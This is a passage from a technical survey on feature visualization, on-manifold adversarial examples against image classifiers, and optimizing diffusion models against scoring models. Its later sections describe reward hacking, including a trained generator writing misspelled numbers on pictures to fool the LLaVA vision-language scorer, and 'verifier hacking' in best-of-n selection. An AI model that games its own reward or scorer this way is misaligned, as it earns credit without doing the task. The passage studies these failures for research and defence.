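response to the image − λ · (distance between the hidden activity of the image and that of the photograph)

The program measures the distance between the original photograph and the altered image in an early layer of the network, and applies the same random transformations to both. Measuring the distance in pixels worked worse because it encouraged faint patterns over the whole image. A large weight λ on the distance leaves the photograph almost unchanged, while a small one lets new content spread across it. Like earlier methods, the program uses a Fourier description of the image.

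In the layer-by-layer comparison, the finished pictures correlated more strongly on average with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other, a result the paper calls "supernatural". This is partly because the objective directly penalizes unfamiliar activity. Still, the result shows that a search can raise a unit's response while the activity inside the network stays typical of the class.

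Pictures that produced typical activity could still mislead viewers. When the search maximized "school bus" from a photograph of an iguana, it added bus-like features to the animal, although the iguana strongly inhibited the school bus output. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected a bus in the photograph. The method therefore adds a mask that reveals changes only where the original photograph already contributed to the response. The method works best for explaining specific mistakes. In one case, the network had classified a barber's shop as a truck, and in the accentuated picture, the folds of a curtain became the truck's side.

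The evidence that feature accentuation helps people is weak. Participants predicted a unit's responses to photographs similar to one that had excited it for an unusual reason. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the unit's most exciting photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports the advantage as statistically significant (p = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about five percentage points for each figure.

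### Looking natural and being processed as natural

Work from 2025 shows that the two properties can come apart in the other direction as well. To evaluate VITAL, Görgün and colleagues compared it with DeepInversion, an older method that raises a class logit while matching statistics of the network's activity on real images. For the classifier DenseNet121, they got these results:

| Images | Correctly classified by DenseNet121 | Distance from real images in late features (FID, lower is better) | Correctly classified by CLIP |
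|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 58.7% |
| MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| Real photographs | not reported | not reported | 70.6% |

By the first two measures, the DeepInversion images were at least as close to photographs as VITAL's were. Yet CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognized only a tenth of them. Another test plotted late-layer activity for five breeds of dog. The Fourier-based visualizations all gathered at one point, away from every photograph. DeepInversion's images landed among the photographs of the correct breed, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. Matching a network's late-layer activity therefore does not guarantee a natural image, since many different inputs can produce similar activity there.

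VITAL can also reproduce accidental correlations in real photographs, a problem that optimization was supposed to solve. Photographs that excite a unit for birds' beaks often contain grass, so matching their activity can bring grass into the visualization. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight each part of the activity by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. Any method that stays close to real examples needs some such correction. The layer-by-layer comparison would not catch the error because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, a realistic cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

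In a 2026 experiment, Zhou and colleagues used their diffusion-based sampler to excite one feature of DINOv3 while also matching a fixed caption. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the caption-matching score rose from 4 to 41 and the pictures' content changed substantially. They present this as a warning against adding a second objective. It also means that a natural-looking picture with the right activation may owe much of its visible content to something other than the feature.

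A picture full of static or scattered eyes is almost certainly off the natural-image manifold, but one that looks like a photograph may still be off it too. People cannot see every change that matters to a network, as in the earlier example with random weights.

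## Attacks confined to a generator's range: do classifiers still fail?

An experimenter can restrict the search to images a generator can produce, rather than judging finished pictures by eye. Any mistake the classifier then makes is on an image within the generator's range. Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, have run this test since the late 2010s.

A mistake found by searching a generator's range can have several explanations. Suppose a generator has learned to draw handwritten 8s, and the search finds a drawing that a classifier labels a 6. The drawing may be a scrawl that nobody would write, which means that the generator's range is wider than the data. It may have turned into a 6, in which case the classifier is right. Or it may be a plausible 8, which means that the classifier makes errors on real data. Only the plausible 8 is an on-manifold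 exploit. The experiments differ mostly in how well they can tell these cases apart.

### On-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, gave the standard definition. An altered image is an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier no longer gives the correct label y, although y is still the most probable label under the true distribution of the data. To find one, they encoded an image as a code z and searched for a small change ζ to that code:

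maximize loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every number in ζ between −0.3 and 0.3

Here dec is the generator, f is the classifier, and the loss is high when the classifier gives y a low probability. Each learned code had ten numbers, which the search also had to keep between −2 and 2. For comparison, an ordinary attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A limit on ζ does not guarantee that the true label stays the same, because a small change to the code could turn a 5 into something more likely to be a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that a generator trained only on 5s would produce only 5s.

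The experiments used four datasets. FONTS, which was built for the study, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so its manifold is known exactly. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier labels male or female), the generators had to be learned from examples.

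To check whether ordinary pixel attacks leave the manifold, they looked for the closest FONTS image to each altered one, which was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about as large as the whole alteration, so the attack had moved away at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold by a flat space through 50 neighbouring images. The right angle is less informative than it sounds, though, because a random alteration would also be close to one. FONTS images have 784 pixels and only six directions of allowed movement, so by the square-root rule from the linear example, about 9% of a random alteration's length would lie along the manifold.

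The latent search also found errors on all four datasets, but with much more difficulty. The changes made visual sense. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues argue that such errors are ordinary generalization errors, the kind a classifier makes on new test images. They trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the latent attack's success rate both fell, while the pixel attack's success rate barely changed. The link between test error and the latent attack's success was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned generators were less accurate.

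They then trained classifiers on the images that the latent attack found, which lowered the error on ordinary test images, most of all on FONTS when training images were scarce. This is good evidence that many of these images resembled real ones, since training on meaningless shapes should not help a classifier recognize real letters. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and absent on Fashion-MNIST. Some images clearly reflected flaws in the generator, such as an irregular "A" that does not belong to any typeface, and most of the altered faces did not look realistic.

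### A task where a program knows the answer

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed both sources of doubt by inventing a task. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier predicts whether the curve crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers describes the waves that make up the curve. A program turns the code into 100 points, draws the image from them, and checks geometrically whether the curve crosses itself.

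Every step from code to image has a usable gradient, so gradient search works here too. Any errors it finds can be attributed to the classifier, because the generator produced the data and its range therefore contains no images from outside the data distribution. The program also recomputes the true label after every change, so a curve that has stopped crossing itself does not count as an error.

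They trained a 34-layer network on 66 million curves without ever repeating one, and attacked it in both ways.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.75% |
| Altered through the code, at the most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Altered pixel by pixel, with a change that is very hard to see | 12.86% |

Confining the attack to the generator's range prevented about 94% of the errors that the pixel attack caused. The latent search still raised the error rate to 5.2%, about four times the 1.25% found by random sampling. This qualifies the claim that on-manifold errors are just generalization errors, although they may be errors of the same kind.

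Pixel attacks do more damage as they get larger, but the latent attack did less damage beyond a certain size. Large changes to the latent code often changed the true label, and they could also turn a difficult curve into an easy one.

"Excusable" in the title refers to how close an error is to the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated this distance by changing the latent code until the recomputed label flipped. About 6% of ordinary curves lay within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the curves that the classifier got wrong without any attack. The errors from the latent attack lay between these groups, and many of those curves are hard for people too. The pixel attack worked on almost any curve, including ones with a large and obvious loop. A few errors from the latent attack were far from the boundary, so some inexcusable errors remained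 even when the attack was confined to the generator's range.

Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with added random noise, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes small pixel changes. This network kept 92.84% accuracy under the same pixel attack, which supports the earlier explanation that classifiers fail off the manifold because training gives them no signal there. The attacks on this network concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, such as where two strands of the curve meet. But when they split each alteration into a part along the original manifold and a part pointing away from it, the second part produced most of the effect.

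These results differ in degree from those of Stutz and colleagues, most likely because of the amount of training data. The earlier classifiers were trained on at most 40,000 images, about 1,700 times fewer than in the later study. When Kindermans and Staats trained a network on roughly 33,000 curves, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 89.35%. Stutz and colleagues found that latent attacks succeed more often on less accurate classifiers, so they should succeed more often on this network. The two studies also treated the boundary between classes differently. Stutz and colleagues assumed that the classes lie on separate manifolds, but a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable. Their method therefore could not measure how close an altered image was to a real change of label.

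Few practical tasks come with 66 million correctly labelled examples. Kindermans and Staats make this point about ImageNet, where the right label for a photograph is sometimes unclear. Their experiment shows how much a perfect range constraint can achieve with a very well-trained classifier, but both conditions are hard to meet.

### Generators that cover more than the data

A learned generator can produce images that its training data would never contain, and for a common design this is unavoidable. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) explain why in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. Such generators are continuous, so a small change to the code makes a small change to the image. Suppose the codes are drawn from a single bell curve, and so form one connected region, while the data fall into two separate clusters. A continuous function can stretch and bend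 the region but cannot split it. If the generator's images cover both clusters, they must also cover a path between them, where there are no data.

Their theorem covers codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data have separate pieces, and the pieces are far enough apart, the generator must assign a density of at least λ to some point where the true density is below λ. Here λ is low enough that the region where the true density is above it contains the whole data manifold. The theorem therefore applies to density weighting as well as range constraints, because a filter that accepted every image with a generator density above λ would let through some of the bridge between pieces.

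Jang and colleagues illustrated the theorem with points in a plane, arranged as crescents, spirals or circles. Generators with too few bell curves joined the clusters, while those with one per cluster mostly kept them apart. The theorem does not give the share of a generator's output that falls on a bridge, and points in a plane are much simpler than photographs. Training one generator per class, as Stutz and colleagues did, avoids bridges between classes but not within a class, such as between 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one.

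The gap between range and data matters for projection defences, which replace each incoming image with the closest image a generator can produce and classify that instead. This should remove any alteration that points away from the manifold. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, showed that such defences fail against a determined attacker. They reduced the accuracy of the best-known one, Defense-GAN, to 3% on handwritten digits, using altered images that stayed close to real ones.

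A classifier behind a projection defence only receives images from the generator's range, so this is a severe failure under a range constraint. Jalal and colleagues note that an image from the range is not guaranteed to be a real image, or even close to one. Kindermans and Staats conclude that the idea behind the defences was sound and that the difficulty is learning a good enough manifold. Their result with a perfect manifold supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because the classifiers and tasks were different and the defence's search for the closest image can fail.

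Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested confined attacks on photographs in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, and the attacks succeeded far more often than those on the curves. They used CelebA faces of 128 by 128 pixels, with codes of 511 numbers and one generator for each of the two classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 97.5% of unaltered faces correctly. Before each attack, they shrank the face's code by about 11%, which makes it more probable under the generator's normal distribution. The attack could then change the code by up to a tenth of a typical code's length. Only 32.8% of the faces kept their correct label.

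The generator causes part of this failure. When Buzhinsky and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, about half of the resulting faces had visible flaws, even though their codes were more probable than the original ones. A code's probability was therefore a poor guide to whether the picture was natural. The problem on handwritten digits was that the search had to make such large changes that it reached codes far outside the range used in training. Even if the generator caused half of the errors on faces, the rest would still far exceed the 5.2% that Kindermans and Staats found. In some of these remaining cases, the face's apparent sex may really have changed, which no program can check.

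Their comparison of classifiers agrees with Stutz and colleagues. Training on noisy images let the face classifier withstand pixel changes about 3.5 times as large, but the latent change needed to fool it stayed the same, at just under a tenth of a typical latent code's length. Across the face and scene classifiers, resistance to latent attacks rose with accuracy on unaltered photographs but not with resistance to pixel attacks. However, they tested only five classifiers per dataset, and on digits the two kinds of resistance did rise together.

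### Natural-looking errors from diffusion models

Diffusion models produce much better images than these early generators, but only from the kind of input they were trained on. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of privacy in face recognition, reports that when a standard attack optimizes a diffusion model's starting noise without further limits, the noise drifts away from the normal distribution used in training. Denoising amplifies the difference, and the resulting faces have halos and double contours.

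A second difficulty appears when the classifier steers the denoising, as in the samplers described earlier. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that the result is often an ordinary picture that the classifier mislabels for no visible reason. It differs from the picture made without steering by a faint pixel pattern like those of ordinary attacks. They suggest that such patterns exist very close to almost every natural image. The diffusion model pulls the picture toward the manifold, the classifier pulls it toward the wrong class, and a picture just off the manifold is the easiest way to satisfy both. If so, a diffusion prior removes visible static but still allows the old errors in a thin layer around the manifold.

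NatADiff counters this in two ways. It averages the classifier's logits over several transformed copies of the image, for the same reason that feature visualization uses jitter. Averaging alone was not enough, so it also steers the diffusion model toward images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. Collins and colleagues chose such images because classifiers often rely on context. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand.

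The resulting pictures fooled the target classifier about as often as those of earlier methods, and fooled other classifiers much more often. They were also closer, as measured by FID, to real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Because the pictures fooled several classifiers, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, which suggests a shortcut that many networks share. However, this result doesn't rule out a change in the true label. A picture designed to mix two classes may have no single correct answer, so the "wrong" answer that several classifiers choose might be reasonable.

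*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also reports errors that carry over well to other classifiers. The attack changes a photograph's code in the compressed space of a diffusion model. The paper attributes the carry-over to the decoder, which tends to produce smooth, coherent changes rather than pixel noise.

Experiments can test whether people accept such pictures as natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) count an attack on a photograph as successful only if people still give the picture its original label, the classifier does not, and people find it no more modified than an untouched photograph. They tested the last condition on six attacks with 346 participants, who each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Three of the attacks, including DiffAttack, used diffusion models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion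 Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first diffusion-based method of this kind.

None of the six attacks passed the test, which required average ratings within 0.2 points of those for real photographs. The test was demanding because participants knew they were looking for alterations, and small changes would rarely have fooled the target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had classified the original photographs correctly and with high confidence. Still, earlier papers often relied on automatic quality measures to show that their pictures looked natural, and these results make such claims doubtful.

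*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) generated images from scratch, so it had no original photograph to preserve. It searched the codes of a fixed generator that produces images of a requested class, staying within a box around the average code. For each of about 20 pairs of classes, it looked for as many different images as possible that the generator produced as one class and the classifier labelled as the other. Each search method could try 650 images per pair. The simplest picked codes at random from the box, without optimization.

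| Classifier | Pairs with an error, random codes | Errors per pair, random codes | Pairs with an error, ATLAS | Errors per pair, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary training | 26% | 1.2 | 95% | 174 |
| CIFAR-10 small photographs, adversarial training | 85% | 10.9 | 100% | 203 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 55% | 15.3 | 100% | 115 |

In an adversarially trained network, random codes alone produced a specific error for more than half of the ImageNet pairs. Directed search within the generator's range found 7 to 145 times as many errors as random codes did. Searching had the same effect on a smaller scale with the curves.

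These counts take the requested class as the true label, so they include any image in which the generator did not produce that class. Limiting each number in the code to a range, like the clipping in DGN-AM, also permits unusual combinations of numbers. Both problems probably inflate the figures, for random codes as well as for ATLAS.

When Gibson and colleagues searched for images of stingrays that the classifier would label as great white sharks, every example they display showed open ocean and none showed the features of a shark. This suggests that the classifier was relying on the background, a contextual shortcut of the kind Collins and colleagues describe. If a stingray is visible in the picture, the error is genuine, and a better generator would not prevent it, because real stingrays also swim in open water.

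## Optimizing a diffusion model against a score: frozen and retrained generators

The searches in the previous section looked for a classifier's mistakes. People who build image generators run a similar search to get pictures that people will like or that follow a prompt more closely. They use a scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement, and the search can also find any errors in that model. The generator is usually a diffusion model.

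A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each of perhaps 50 steps. Most of the models in this section also take a text prompt. Some sampling procedures draw random numbers only at the start, and others add fresh noise at every step, but in both cases the prompt and the random numbers determine the picture. For a fixed prompt, sampling is therefore a function M that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture M(z), so z serves as a latent code.

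There are two ways to raise the score r(M(z)). The first is to freeze the model M and search for a better z, which imposes a range constraint. The second is to train the model's weights until ordinary random z give high-scoring pictures. This leaves only a starting-point constraint unless the training includes a penalty.

### The length of a random noise vector

Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a 512 × 512 pixel image to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so sampling begins by drawing 16,384 numbers from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of this vector is the sum of their squares, each of which has an average of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum therefore has an average of 16,384 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384), or about 181. Taking the square root gives a length of about 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. More than 99% of draws have a length between 126 and 130,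 so nearly all noise vectors lie in a thin shell.

The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, about 10^3,558 times that of a vector of length 128. Yet nobody will ever draw a vector close to it, because there is far less volume near zero than at distances around 128.

A plain gradient search doesn't keep the vector on the shell, and a denoising network, like the older generators, can fail badly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

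Staying on the shell also doesn't guarantee that a vector resembles a random draw. A vector whose first 8,192 numbers are all +1 and whose last 8,192 are all −1 has a length of exactly 128, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It would pass any check of those three quantities, including the penalty on mean and spread that Szokalski and Modrzejewski used. But if the vector is split into neighbouring pairs and the two numbers in each are multiplied, the average product is 1. For a random draw, that average would almost always be within 0.03 of zero.

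### Gradient ascent on the noise

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) backpropagated the score through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and adjusted the noise to raise the score. Their sampler adds noise at every step, and they optimized all of it, roughly 820,000 numbers per image, because the score rose faster with more numbers to adjust.

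In a toy experiment, a small diffusion model was trained on points in a flat ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre, and its samples were rewarded for closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring. Within the ring, the reward is highest on the part of the outer edge nearest that point. After 1,000 steps of noise search, every sample had left the ring, although the model's weights had not changed. A frozen diffusion model can therefore produce samples outside the region covered by its training data, as the older generators in the previous section could.

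In one test, Tang and colleagues used the prompt "black duck" and average pixel brightness as the score. After 50 steps the duck was white. They count this as leaving the model's distribution, which is correct for the distribution given this prompt. But white ducks are common in photographs, so the example shows a mismatch with the prompt rather than an unnatural image.

They attribute both failures to the noise drifting into regions that random draws almost never reach. To prevent this, they split the noise vector into pairs and measure how far the averages are from 0, the variances from 1 and the correlation within pairs from 0. A formula gives an upper limit on the probability that a random draw would deviate that much on each measure, and the search adds the logarithm of this limit to the score. They repeat the check on many random reorderings of the vector, since reordering a vector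 does not change its probability.

The vector of +1s and −1s would fail this check in its original order, but the reordering partly defeats the check's purpose. A penalty averaged over all reorderings is the same for every arrangement of the same numbers, and the +1s and −1s look uncorrelated once shuffled. The penalty is therefore good at detecting unusual values but poor at detecting usual values in an unusual pattern.

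The penalty still helped in practice. Tang and colleagues combined prompts for black animals with a reward for brightness, and prompts for white animals with a reward for darkness, and ran each search from 1,000 random starts. With the penalty, the score rose a little more slowly, but the pictures fitted their prompts better throughout. In the examples they show, the animal kept its colour and the background turned completely white or black. The original model rarely produces such backgrounds from prompts alone, so even the penalized search reached pictures that are rare in normal use.

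They also searched for high scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a model trained on 176,000 human ratings of pictures on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares the search with choosing the best of many random pictures and with two methods that train the weights.

| Method | Weights | Time on one processor | Average aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | Frozen | 2 seconds per picture | 5.37 |
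| Best of many random pictures | Frozen | 10 minutes per picture | 6.53 |
| Noise search | Frozen | 3 minutes per picture | 7.20 |
| Noise search, longest run | Frozen | About 5 minutes per picture | 8.59 |
| DDPO | Trained | About 56 hours, once | 7.18 |
| AlignProp | Trained | About 12 hours, once | 8.94 |

Freezing the weights did little to limit the score. The longest noise search came within 0.35 points of the best trained model. Penalizing improbable noise had no significant effect on how fast this score rose during the search, but it prevented a drop in the pictures' scores on two other models of human preference.

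### Short searches with several scores

The method of Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture. It works on diffusion models that other researchers have retrained to make a picture in a single step, so the gradient has to pass through only one step. The name stands for reward-based noise optimization. The search maximizes a weighted sum of scores plus 0.01 times

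K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise vector and d is how many numbers it contains. Apart from a constant, K is the log-probability of that length in a random draw. It peaks at √(d − 1), which is 128 for 16,384 numbers, so it pulls the vector toward the shell and not toward zero. This is density weighting applied to the length alone.

A noise length of 138 is about 10⁴² times less probable than a length of 128, which lowers K by 98, but K is multiplied by 0.01, so the penalty is only about one point. ImageReward, one of the scores, ranges from −2 to 2 for most pictures. A large enough error in a scoring model could therefore outweigh the penalty and favor noise that no random draw would produce. K also does not penalize patterns in the noise if its length stays within the shell.

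Eyring and colleagues report that the pictures stayed coherent in practice. In one test, the score rewarded one colour and penalized the other two, so its maximum is a plain rectangle of pure red or blue. The search first recoloured a car and then began on the background, but the picture did not collapse into a single colour. They attribute this to the frozen model and the typical noise. The search was also short, at ten steps in this test and 50 in their main experiments, and they note that reaching the true maximum would be undesirable because it would exploit the scoring models. The test does not separate the effect of the generator from the effect of stopping early.

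They also guard against the errors of any single score by combining four. When the search used only CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, objects had the right colours more often (0.66 on a benchmark, up from 0.55), but the aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. With all four scores, colour accuracy reached 0.78 and the aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.65 to 5.70. The best evidence that the gains are real is that most pictures also improved on a score left out of the search, between 74% and 98% of them depending on the model and the score. Paid raters preferred the optimized pictures to the originals up to 77% of the time.

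Eyring and colleagues had less success with the aesthetic predictor. Optimizing it raised its score but did not always make the pictures look better. They suspect that this predictor is easier to exploit because it rates the picture without seeing the prompt.

The search also made the pictures for a given prompt more varied. The average similarity between pictures from 50 random starts fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.84 to 0.76 for another. Each search starts from different random noise and changes it only moderately, so the searches do not converge on one picture.

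### Choosing among finished pictures

The simplest search generates n pictures from random noise and keeps the one with the highest score. This limits how far the results can drift from the model's usual output. If the model produces a certain kind of picture with probability p, the search returns that kind with probability at most n × p, because it can only choose from the n candidates. With 100 candidates, for example, no kind of picture can become more than 100 times as common.

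*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with 200 prompts and the equivalent of about 96 candidates per prompt. The table shows average scores, and higher is better. The scores in the last column come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that was not used in the search.

| Score used to choose | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
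|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing pictures by aesthetic score lowered their fit to the prompt, and choosing them by CLIPScore lowered their aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues call a scoring model a "verifier" and this effect "verifier hacking". The aesthetic predictor often gives high scores to heavily stylized pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore gives little weight to visual quality. The damage was small, and the language model still rated every set of chosen pictures above the original set. The damage was somewhat larger on an accuracy benchmark, where choosing by aesthetic score reduced the share of correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58.

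Ma and colleagues generated pictures of ImageNet classes and kept the ones that a classifier recognized most strongly. The selected pictures were easier to recognize, but as the number of candidates grew, the set became less varied and so less like the real photographs. This happened because the classifier scores each picture separately, so the selection doesn't favor variety.

When a search chooses among a few pictures generated from ordinary random noise, the factor of n limits how far the result drifts from the distribution the model has learned. Ma and colleagues argue that searched pictures stay within that distribution because the search does not change the model, but Tang and colleagues' samples left the ring while the weights were frozen, so freezing the weights is not enough. Ma and colleagues also tried two searches that refine the noise or the half-finished picture in small random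 steps, but these usually ended with slightly lower target scores than plain selection.

Selection remains common. According to Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, developers often score the candidates with multimodal language models, which read both pictures and text. Their method scores the generator's internal activity instead, which cuts the time for generating and scoring by 63%. More efficient scoring lets developers compare more candidates in the same time, and the limit on drift loosens in proportion to the number of candidates. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that people could use the pictures such searches find to attack the scoring model, and suggests using the same pictures to train a more robust one.

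### Training the weights: static and written numbers

Once training can change the weights, the generator is no longer limited to its original range. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by trial and error. The model generates a batch of 256 pictures, and a scoring function rates them. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to above-average pictures more probable and those that led to below-average pictures less probable. This method is denoising diffusion policy optimization, listed as DDPO in the earlier table. It limits the size of each update but does not penalize the total distance from the original model.

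Some of the scores measured the size of the image file after JPEG compression. Rewarding small files led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. Rewarding large files led it to add sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually to produce only high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. JPEG compresses smooth areas well and noise badly, so noise scores highly when large files are rewarded. This is the kind of off-manifold extreme that direct pixel optimization reaches, even though the generator started as a model of natural images.

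The other failure occurred when Black and colleagues tried to train the policy to draw the number of animals named in the prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. The policy learned to write the number on the picture. One example shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA is known to be vulnerable to such writing, so the lettering could earn the reward without the right number of turtles.

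This exploit is on-manifold. The spelling is poor, as it often was in generated pictures at the time, but pictures of animals with words above them are common. Keeping the policy closer to natural images would not remove the incentive to add text, because posters and captioned pictures are natural images too. Fixing this error requires a scoring model that counts the turtles.

Training also altered the style of the pictures, a change that nobody had rewarded. With prompts such as an animal riding a bike or playing chess, the pictures followed the prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or drawings. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily.

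Training also produced good pictures that the original model had failed to make. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce, but progress on other animals carried over to it. Starting from the original model therefore does not limit the policy to what that model could already do, which is also why the policy could come to produce static.

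Black and colleagues did not study how to prevent these failures. For their displayed results, they looked through saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate. They measured one case, training a model on ImageReward and scoring its pictures with the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 rated pictures, a decline they describe as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

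### Why maximizing the score alone removes variety

Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to maximize a score would ideally end up producing a single output, and the same holds for image generators. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) state this as a lemma in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. If a generator can represent any distribution over pictures and the objective is the average score, then for each prompt the optimal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture.

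A generator's average score is the average of the scores of individual pictures, weighted by their probability, so it cannot exceed the highest individual score. It reaches that maximum only if every lower-scoring picture has zero probability. If several pictures tie for the highest score, any division of the probability among them is optimal. Even if the two best pictures score 9.0 and 9.1, the optimal generator always produces the one that scores 9.1.

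Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is inevitable without some further constraint and is not caused by deficient scores. That is true of the loss of variety, which is mainly what they mean by reward hacking. But if the score measured quality perfectly, the one picture the generator ended up producing would be a good one. The generator keeps producing the wrong number of turtles only because LLaVA describes the pictures incorrectly, and adding variety to the policy would not correct that.

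The lemma assumes a policy with unlimited flexibility and training that runs to the end. Real training has neither, but it still reduces variety. Jena and colleagues trained models with DRaFT, which follows the gradient of the score back through the denoising steps, and they changed only a small set of added weights, called LoRA. The models lost most of their variety. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn", SDXL, a larger model, produced a range of poses and backgrounds before this training and almost the same composition from every random start afterward.

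The lemma also rules out an earlier proposed remedy, switching off parts of the reward at random during training. The average of the remaining parts is another score, so maximizing it also leads to a single picture.

### The optimum under a penalty for leaving the original model

The usual remedy is density weighting, with the same price β for departing from the original model as in the KL penalty for language models. The formula for the best policy under that penalty can also be derived by asking when no further change would help. If p(x) is again the original probability of picture x and q(x) its probability under the trained policy, the objective is the average, over pictures drawn from q, of

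r(x) − β · log(q(x)/p(x))

Suppose someone moves a tiny amount of probability from picture x to picture y. The objective changes in proportion to

[r(y) − β · log(q(y)/p(y))] − [r(x) − β · log(q(x)/p(x))]

At the optimum, no such move can help in either direction, so the expression in brackets must have the same value for every picture. Call that value c. Then r(x) − β · log(q(x)/p(x)) = c, and solving for q gives

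q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / exp(c/β)

This is the earlier formula, with exp(c/β) as the constant Z. A picture the original model could never produce keeps a probability of zero, but one it produces very rarely can become common.

How common depends sharply on β. Suppose the scoring model has one flaw. A certain kind of picture, which the original model produces once in a million attempts, scores 10 points above everything else, and all other pictures score the same. Its share of the optimal policy's output is

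10⁻⁶ · exp(10/β) / [10⁻⁶ · exp(10/β) + 1 − 10⁻⁶]

| Price β | Multiplier exp(10/β) | Share of outputs that use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.72 | About 1.1 million | About half |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.5 takes the exploit from an occasional output to nearly all of the output. A policy that produces only the exploit has a divergence from the original model of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. At β = 1, the penalty is 13.8 points and the gain in score is 10, so full exploitation is a net loss. It becomes a net gain at β = 0.5, where the penalty is 6.9 points.

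The abrupt change makes the flaw hard to find by inspection. At β = 1, a sample of 20 pictures would contain no exploits about 65% of the time, yet the next setting, with a slightly weaker penalty, could produce many. Choosing the best of 96 random pictures is far safer here, since it would return the exploit less than 0.01% of the time. But it also misses large improvements that depend on good pictures that are equally rare.

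The formula does not depend on whether the exploit looks natural. If the original model produces turtles with a written number one time in a thousand, this exploit needs a score lead of only 6.9β points to make up half the output. Static might be so improbable under the original model that no plausible score could offset it. The penalty is therefore strongest against off-manifold extremes and weakest against exploits that resemble the training data.

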